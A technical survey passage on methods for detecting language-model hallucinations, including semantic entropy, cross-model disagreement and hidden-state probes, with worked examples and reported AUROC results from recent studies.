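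1. Sample several answers to the question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, checks both directions. If each answer entails the other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate each group's probability $p(C_j)$ as its share of the answers.
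4. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities:

$$SE = -\sum_j p(C_j)\log_2 p(C_j)$$

Suppose the five answers are "Toronto", "The answer is Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "Ottawa". All five strings differ, so their entropy is 2.32 bits. The first two mean the same thing, which leaves four meanings with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five different wordings of "Ottawa" would also have a string entropy of 2.32 bits, but their semantic entropy would be 0.

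The entailment check has to run both ways. "Toronto" and "Ottawa" both entail "a city in Ontario", so a one-way check could put all three answers in one group even though "Toronto" and "Ottawa" conflict.

Some versions replace the counts in step 3 with the model's probabilities for the answers, summed within each group. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) used this version. If the two Toronto answers together had 80% of the total probability and the others had 10%, 6% and 4%, the semantic entropy would be 1.02 bits instead of 1.92. Probabilities provide information that counts from five draws can't, but long answers get low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens.

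### Few samples and hard boundaries

A small sample often misses some of the meanings a model could produce. If a meaning has a 10% chance of appearing in each answer, five samples miss it 59% of the time and ten miss it 35% of the time. Entropy computed from counts of five samples can also take only seven values, so many questions tie.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe a correction that estimates the number of meanings, including those the sample missed. If $N$ answers fall into $K$ groups and $n_1$ of the groups contain a single answer, the estimate is

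$$\hat{K} = \frac{KN}{N-n_1}$$

The Canada example has four groups, three of which contain only one answer, so the estimate is 4 × 5 / (5 − 3), or 10 meanings. If all five answers agree, there are no single-answer groups and the estimate stays at 1. The correction therefore changes nothing when semantic entropy is already 0.

Grouping answers by meaning adds another source of error because it forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. "Ottawa, Ontario" entails "Ottawa" but not the reverse, so a check that requires entailment in both directions may separate two correct answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and the best similarity threshold ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. Two long financial summaries that differ in one figure can easily exceed such a threshold and be grouped together.

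Graded measures skip the groups and use the similarity $s$ of each pair of answers directly. The simplest is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

$$U = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(r_k,r_j)$$

If $s$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, this is the Gini impurity of the groups, which is 0.72 in the Canada example. If $s$ can also take values in between, near-synonyms add only a little to the score.

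Von Neumann entropy is a graded version of semantic entropy. The similarities between $n$ answers form a square matrix. Dividing this matrix by $n$ makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, as group probabilities do, so the entropy formula can be applied to them. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.9 gives an entropy of 0.29 bits, whereas hard grouping would give 0 bits with a threshold of 0.85 and 1 bit with a threshold of 0.95.

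Pawar and colleagues compared these versions on up to 200 questions per dataset. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Corrected for missed meanings | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.668 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.750 |
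| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.774 |

The correction for missed meanings made little difference. Graded similarity helped most on the financial summaries and cheques, where a single wrong figure can be the only error. This suggests that GPT-5.4's answers varied there and that the threshold had merged them. But with GPT-4.1 mini, the same measure scored only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques.

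### How it compares with other detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same generated answers from 17 datasets, with five extra samples per question for the detectors that needed them. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were correct. The table gives average AUROCs on question answering for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
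|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Similarity of wording among samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are under the model that generated them. It needs only one run, yet it did better than semantic entropy on all four models. SelfCheckGPT uses repeated samples but compares them with the answer under test. If four of five samples give Ottawa and the answer under test is Toronto, semantic entropy is fairly low, but SelfCheckGPT's comparison shows that Toronto disagrees with most of the samples. This may explain part of SelfCheckGPT's lead.

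Grouping errors probably explain some of the rest. On mathematics, semantic entropy scored 0.509 with Llama-3.1-8B, close to chance, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.810. Two worked solutions can reach the same result without either entailing the other's steps, so an entailment test may separate them. Althoubi got much better results with other models by comparing only the final answers, which seems safer whenever a long response ends in a short answer.

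Datta and colleagues tested detectors on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and also found that detectors reading internal activity beat those comparing samples. The models were much less accurate in Bengali and Urdu than in English, and this drop was often several times larger than the drop in the detectors' performance.

In very small models, semantic entropy can give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found this in 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The failure rate differed by a factor of up to 37 between the three subject areas, so a result pooled over them may mostly reflect which subject produces more varied answers.

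### Combining meaning with token probabilities

Token probabilities may reveal doubt when all the samples agree in meaning. The CoCoA method, which Pawar and colleagues included in their comparison, multiplies the two kinds of signal:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-s(y^*,y_i)\bigr]$$

Here $u(y^*)$ is high when the model gave the answer $y^*$ a low probability, and the other factor is the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples $y_i$. Because the score is the product of the two, it is close to 0 whenever the samples agree with the answer, even if $u(y^*)$ is high.

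Pawar and colleagues proposed three alternatives. TopK uses only token probabilities, averaged over all samples, and the variation in confidence between samples. A gated detector uses semantic entropy if the samples fall into several groups, and a classifier trained on token probabilities if there is only one group. A stacked detector gives both kinds of signal to one classifier for every question.

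The stacked detector led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. Measures that used meaning alone led in one. The stacked detector was also within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20 of the 26, but it needs labelled failures from the same kind of task. On every dataset, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

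When the samples form a single group, token probabilities only partly help to tell wrong answers from right ones. In those cases, TopK scores were typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer, compared with about 50% expected from an uninformative score.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, argues that token probabilities carry almost no information in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In one example, a small Qwen model answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that gave D nearly all the probability would hardly ever sample another letter, so the zero may come from how the experiment measured token entropy. The entropy of the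 five sampled answers, 1.92 bits, still caused a router to send the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

### The same wrong answer every time

If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for Australia's capital, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as if it had answered "Canberra" all ten times. The spread of answers measures how uncertain the model is between them, which predicts errors only to the extent that the model is more uncertain when it is wrong.

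Models often give the same wrong answer in every sample. When Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, all ten were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations. Pawar and colleagues found that all the samples fell into one group for 39% of hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% on the financial summaries, although their grouping threshold probably merged some answers that differed. In Mudgal's experiments, Gemma3-1B repeated its wrong answers so consistently that the router had no disagreement to act on.

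Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to detect such errors. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that they distinguished confidently wrong outputs from confabulations, their word for the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy is meant to catch. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur however someone phrases the question, and calls an error that disappears under an equivalent phrasing a "semantic illusion". Sampling ten answers to one phrasing could miss a semantic illusion too, but sampling answers to several phrasings might expose it.

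In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on four models, while probes of the models' internal activity had 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.94. On three datasets of more ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B's outputs were about as informative as its internal activity. The probability it assigned to an answer being true had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a detector that used its internal activity.

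The TruthfulQA comparison may exaggerate the gap. The probes used the model's activity on answers from the dataset, including right and wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question, however well it measured uncertainty. Cho and colleagues also leave open whether the probes would work on answers the models write freely.

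A very simple version of their detector reduces the model's internal activity to between two and eight dimensions, averages it separately for correct and wrong answers, and checks which average a new answer is closer to. This did about as well as a trained probe. With GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC that the full dataset gave.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether this activity affects a model's answers. They shifted Qwen2-7B's activity towards the pattern for correct answers while it wrote, and its error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52%. A shift the other way raised it to 61%, and shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Qwen2-7B's activity therefore contains some information about common misconceptions that is not fully used in its answers. But detectors trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets.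 Training on several datasets raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models in that test.

### Training a model to vary its wrong answers

Li, Dai and Li tried to make semantic entropy more useful by changing the model instead of the detector. They used supervised training to give a model several correct answers to each question, worded differently but with the same meaning. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The better output was a list of varied wordings of the correct answer, and the worse one was a list of near-copies.

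Neither method gives the model examples of varied wrong answers. Its errors vary more as a side effect, perhaps because a model that avoids repeating one phrase will paraphrase an answer it knows but give a different answer when it doesn't know. After the supervised training, semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. At a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged, the share of hallucinations that semantic entropy missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

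| Model, on TriviaQA | AUROC before | After DPO | After both | Accuracy before | After DPO | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.772 | 66.3% | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.778 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 69.3% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.732 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 52.8% |

DPO alone seems the better choice, since it improved detection on these trivia questions without making the models less accurate. Using both methods detected errors better but lowered accuracy by five to eight percentage points, so there were more errors to detect. Some of the improvement comes from fine-tuning in general. Ordinary supervised training, with one answer per question, raised Qwen's AUROC to 0.803 but cut its accuracy to 48%.

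The fine-tuned model's semantic entropy also predicted errors in the original model's answers. Engineers could therefore use the original to answer questions and the fine-tuned copy only to detect errors, which avoids the loss of accuracy. But because the score is computed without the original's answer, it mostly identifies questions that are difficult for both models and gives little information about whether a particular answer is wrong.

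### Asking other models

A model that firmly believes a misconception may simply learn to state it in ten different ways. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for such errors by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Let $r_k$ be the model's own answers, $r_j^{(i)}$ the answers of model $i$ among $m$ others, and $n$ the number of answers from each. They define three quantities:

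$$U_{\text{within}} = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s(r_k,r_j)$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s\bigl(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

$$U_{\text{between}} = U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{within}}$$

Within-model uncertainty is the graded measure of spread described earlier. Total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and those of the other models. Hamidieh and colleagues treat the within-model part as aleatoric uncertainty and the between-model part as epistemic uncertainty.

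Suppose two of five models always answer "Sydney" to a question and the other three always answer "Canberra". If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones, within-model uncertainty is 0 for every model, so between-model uncertainty equals total uncertainty. Each Sydney model agrees with one of its four peers, so its average similarity to them is 1/4 and its total uncertainty is 0.75. Each Canberra model agrees with two of its four peers and has a total of 0.5. The score can therefore differ between models on the same question, so it doesn't measure only the question's difficulty.

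Between-model uncertainty can also be negative. If a model says "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, while the other models always say "Canberra", its within-model uncertainty is 0.48 and its total is 0.40. Its between-model uncertainty is therefore −0.08, which is hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty. The total is the more useful score in practice.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. They measured similarity with embeddings and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge correctness.

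Across all models and tasks combined, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for within-model uncertainty. The table gives averages over the five models for six tasks, including accuracy when each model could refuse the 20% of questions with the highest scores.

| Task | AUROC, within | AUROC, total | Accuracy at 80% coverage, within | Accuracy at 80% coverage, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
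| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The improvement on HotpotQA is the most convincing because each model made 29 to 42 errors there. On CoQA and translation, each model made only three to nine errors, so a few answers could change the result considerably. Total uncertainty had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve on all ten tasks, including those where its accuracy at 80% coverage was slightly worse.

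The comparison also worked on the errors it was designed to find. Among the 5% of answers with the least within-model uncertainty, between-model uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Including weaker models can make the score less predictive, however. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, but its AUROC on that dataset fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when the score included the other four, probably because they often disagreed with its correct answers.

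### When models share their mistakes

Suppose four of five models answer that Australia's capital is Sydney and one answers Canberra. Each of the four matches three of the other four models and gets a total uncertainty of 0.25, while the correct model gets the maximum score of 1. Comparing models therefore helps only if their errors differ, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can make the method underestimate uncertainty.

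Comparing one model's answers with another's should help catch confident errors such as misconceptions, but in Hamidieh and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, the average AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. They attribute the small gain to questions with several acceptable answers. Shared misconceptions would have the same effect, and models that learn from much of the same text are likely to share them.

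Direct measurements show that models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this agreement, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

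*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Both shared errors and the weaker models' votes lowered the majority vote's accuracy.

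These results come from multiple-choice questions, which limit how much wrong answers can differ. Wrong free-text answers to obscure factual questions may vary much more, which would explain why Hamidieh's method helped on SimpleQA.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared numerical forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters, who answered different questions. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts reduces that variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

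### Questions with several good answers

A model's answers can also differ in meaning when all of them are correct. One AmbigQA question asks how large a criminal jury is. Jury size varies between jurisdictions, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct. A model that gives all four has high semantic entropy but makes no errors. Li, Dai and Li attribute some weak results on NQ-Open to the same problem, where correct but different answers fall into separate groups.

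Disagreement is a less reliable sign of error when a question has several good answers, and comparing models makes this worse if each model prefers a different one. Hamidieh and colleagues found that between-model uncertainty worked best on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions. Across datasets, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the models' successes overlapped. In those tasks, the models gave similar answers when they were right and different ones when they were wrong. Between-model uncertainty worked poorly on news summaries, which can be good in many different ways.

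In tasks without a single correct answer, a panel of models may also add less variety than its size suggests. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked 16 models from ten families to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases. They measured variety with the Vendi score, the exponential of von Neumann entropy, which could range from 1 to 16. The panel averaged the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations per case, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from one model. Cases that psychotherapists could reasonably read in several ways did not produce more disagreement than the others.

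When Vega-Barbas and colleagues changed the panel of models, a different model became the one that differed most from the rest. A model's score in Hamidieh's method also depends on which other models it is compared with, so the same answer could look risky in one panel and safe in another.

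## Reading correctness from a model's internal activity

Comparing repeated answers takes many runs and misses errors that recur in every run. A probe needs only one run, and predicts errors from the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. But those numbers contain information about the question as well as the model's progress on it, so a probe can score well just by identifying hard questions.

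### Building a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used hidden states to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would solve a programming task. The model has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. The procedure was:

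1. Choose a token and a layer. Di Cicco chose the last token of the prompt, which the model processes before it writes any code, and considered the top eight layers.
2. Run the model on 444 programming tasks and record the hidden state for each.
3. Let the model write its code, run the code against unit tests, and label it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The model passed 40% of the tasks.
4. Put all 2,560 numbers on the same scale and compress them into a shorter list that keeps 95% of their variation.
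5. Fit a logistic regression on 80% of the tasks.
6. Calculate the AUROC on the other 20%, and repeat with 50 random splits.

The logistic regression computes

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the compressed hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights. Each split had about 355 training tasks, far fewer than the 2,560 numbers, so an unrestricted regression could have fitted the training labels perfectly by chance. Compression and a penalty on large weights reduce this risk. The average AUROC was 0.881, and the choice among the eight layers hardly mattered.

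Each task contributed one attempt, so no task could appear in both the training and the test data. Studies that sample several answers per question have to split the data by question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model split related examples at random, which inflated its results.

The correctness label also needs a careful definition when a model judges existing code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) distinguishes whether the program passes its tests from whether the model's yes-or-no verdict is right. A hidden state that clearly indicates "this program fails" predicts that the program will fail its tests and that the model's verdict will be right.

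### Before, during or after the answer

A probe on the last prompt token can save the compute needed to generate an answer, but like any score based on the question alone, it can't detect a mistake the model makes while generating one.

Probes can also predict correctness partway through a solution. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused models during mathematics problems and had them write a question about their own partial solution. A probe then predicted the share of continuations that would reach a correct answer. It worked best when it combined the hidden states from before and after the question, even though the question was still unanswered. Its Brier score ranged from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

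Those Brier scores are less impressive than they look. Without its thinking mode, the larger model's majority answers were right on 88.5% of the competition problems in one dataset, so always forecasting 88.5% would score about 0.10 there. The forecasts also didn't help much with fixing errors. When the probe predicted trouble, a second copy of the model usually answered the question and the first copy rewrote the doubtful step. These rewrites made correct solutions wrong about as often as they fixed wrong ones.

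A probe that reads a finished answer can use everything the model wrote, but it may be checking a stated answer rather than forecasting one. Kirin first read the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. In one set of 1,557 answers to logic questions, 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line. Kirin's 48-token test avoids this problem by covering only answers in which the model had not yet committed to a conclusion.

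### A hard question or a failing attempt?

Longer programming tasks tend to be harder, and prompt length alone predicted Di Cicco's labels with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842.

But length is only one sign of difficulty. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers. Suppose each tier had 100 tasks and the model passed 85%, 30% and 5% of them, which gives the same 40% overall. A predictor given only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.87. Di Cicco's probe may therefore mostly detect how hard a task is.

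Researchers use three controls to separate difficulty from the model's own state:

- A text-only baseline predicts errors from the words of the question or from simple features such as its length. If it does as well as the probe, access to the hidden states has added nothing.
- A probe on another model's hidden states tests whether an outside observer could do as well. This is a stricter test, because another language model can represent difficulty that word counts miss.
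- A comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant.

The second control tests for privileged access and the third tests for information about a particular attempt, so a probe can pass one and fail the other.

### Where models disagree about which questions they get right

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied the second control to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained a self-probe on its hidden states and external probes on the other models' hidden states for the same questions. All the probes for a given model were trained on the same labels, which recorded whether that model had answered each question correctly. They also tried an embedding model of similar size as the external model.

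The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the question in every fifth layer, and Ashuach and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over layers.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. External probes did as well for all three models in mathematics and for Qwen and Llama on factual questions, where Gemma's self-probe was ahead by about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent questions better. In Varshney and colleagues' router, too, another model's activity often predicted a model's errors better than the model's own activity did.

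Ashuach and colleagues suspected that they were missing a difference because the models agreed so often. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 50 that both get right, a probe that perfectly detected the second model's successes would predict the first model's errors with an AUROC of 0.79, even if it had no other information about the first model.

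The probes were therefore tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without being retrained on them. Retraining could have taught an external probe to reverse its prediction, because the outside model is right here exactly when the target is wrong.

On the factual questions, self-probes now did significantly better than external probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They closed about 5% of the distance between the best external probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. This advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and then grew, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts gradually and that its hidden state reflects how well the retrieval went. Self-probes had no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K the external probes were ahead at most layers. Small neural networks used as probes gave the same pattern.

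A gap of 5% is small in absolute terms. When Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen-3-32B as an additional observer, they reported both the difference in AUROC and the share of the distance closed, which together determine the AUROCs. For Gemma on TriviaQA, these were 0.034 and 6.8%, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Across the three original models and the factual datasets, the self-probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. The gap stayed significant in seven of the nine combinations.

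The test on disputed questions also puts external probes at a disadvantage. In the two-model example above, the probe that perfectly detected the second model's successes would score 0 on the 20 disputed questions. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the other model's state leads the external probe to wrong predictions, rather than because the model's own state helps the self-probe. Either way, hidden states on factual questions contain information specific to the model, but the gap doesn't measure how useful that information is.

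Mathematics may differ because the difficulty of a problem lies mainly in its structure, which any competent model can represent, whereas knowing a fact depends on what a particular model learned. The probes also read only the question, and a model that makes an arithmetic slip on the tenth line of its answer may show no sign of it before it starts writing.

### Predicting correctness from other models' records

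An outside observer may not need hidden states to judge whether a model's answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model's answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

In one test, the predictors saw only the question, taken from a broad exam called MMLU. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Xiao and colleagues take the result as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, but on this measure neither predictor learned enough for the comparison to reveal much about whether Llama had an advantage.

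When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers.

They then trained one general predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, and compared it with specialised predictors, each trained on a single model's answers. On MMLU, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B's errors, against 0.857 for the specialised one. For Gemma3-27B's errors, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The general predictor also did better on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, at 0.876 against 0.853. Some of this lead may come from the amount of training data, since the general predictor saw about eight times as many examples as each specialised one.

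Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out which ones the predictor relied on. The question, the chosen answer and the wording of the full response each improved accuracy. The name of the model that gave the answer mattered much less. When the only other inputs were the question and the chosen answer, removing the name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

Most of the predictor's skill therefore seems to come from information about which answers are right and which questions models tend to get right. Because its input includes the answer, it can still rate two answers to the same question differently. It provides evidence about a particular attempt without access to the model that made it.

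### Two answers to the same question

Kirin used the third control on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved synthetic logic questions, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. On the first set of questions, the 48-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, well above the 0.515 from token probabilities but closer to the 0.686 from a baseline that used only the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof.

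Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the analysis in advance. A baseline using token probabilities and six facts about each question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

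Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The token probabilities and question features did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Question difficulty can't explain the probe's result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

But the text itself also contained this signal. A classifier that used word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, and a fine-tuned language model did so in 72%. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the conclusion usually appeared earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where it did and in 52% of the others. The model may have been rushing towards its wrong answers in a way that already showed in the opening words.

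The result didn't clearly extend to other settings. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the Ouro model. Neither figure was distinguishable from chance. When several finished answers to a logic question were available, using the early probe along with their agreement didn't measurably improve decisions about when to refuse to answer, compared with using agreement alone.

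### Which reasoning failures probes miss

A wrong final answer can have different causes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted the wrong reasoning traces of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each trace, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They called a trace unrecoverable from a point if at most 10% of restarts succeeded from that point and from each later point they tested.

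If a trace was unrecoverable from the start, the problem was probably too hard for the model. Other traces became unrecoverable at one particular step. The rest were near misses, which stayed recoverable throughout but ended in a wrong answer.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether final answers were right. The table shows how often the probe rated a wrong trace at least 50% likely to be correct.

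| Kind of wrong trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Made unrecoverable by one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe did much better on near misses than on the first row, where a detector of hard problems should do best. One possible reason is that the model was still undecided at the end of a near miss and its hidden state reflected this. In the other traces, it may have settled on a wrong answer.

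This pattern depends on the probe. In the 8B model, this probe rated a trace ruined by one step as more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of comparisons. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the success rates of the restarts, did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in design, so the difference in training labels may not explain the whole reversal.

Overall, the first probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked or checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe's advantage is small, given that it requires access to the model's internals.

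Finding the step that ruined a trace was harder still. With the 4B model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always picked a point the same fraction of the way through the trace. The labels may partly explain this result, because a handful of restarts gives only a rough estimate of where recovery became impossible.

### Transfer to new questions

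Probes often do much worse on data unlike their training data. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on data like its training data and 0.62 on new data. For a probe based on the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The same attention measure had an AUROC of 0.74 without a trained probe, so training on one kind of data gave no benefit on another.

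Hidden states still carry information about correctness on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes worked well when researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately. But the relationship between hidden states and correctness differed between datasets, so weights fitted to one dataset pointed in the wrong direction on another. The problem was worst for long answers, though it depended heavily on how the researchers scored correctness.

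Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest one reason for this. When they reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions and on MATH, but not on GSM1K. A probe that has learned which topics a model knows poorly has little information for predicting errors that depend on the structure of a word problem. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA detectors improved on other datasets after training on several kinds of question, and mixed training data seems a sensible precaution in general.

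A fair test of transfer also requires choosing the layer before testing on new data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) chose each probe's layer on TriviaQA alone, then applied the probe unchanged to two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. Choosing the best layer on the new data would require labels that a deployed system wouldn't have.

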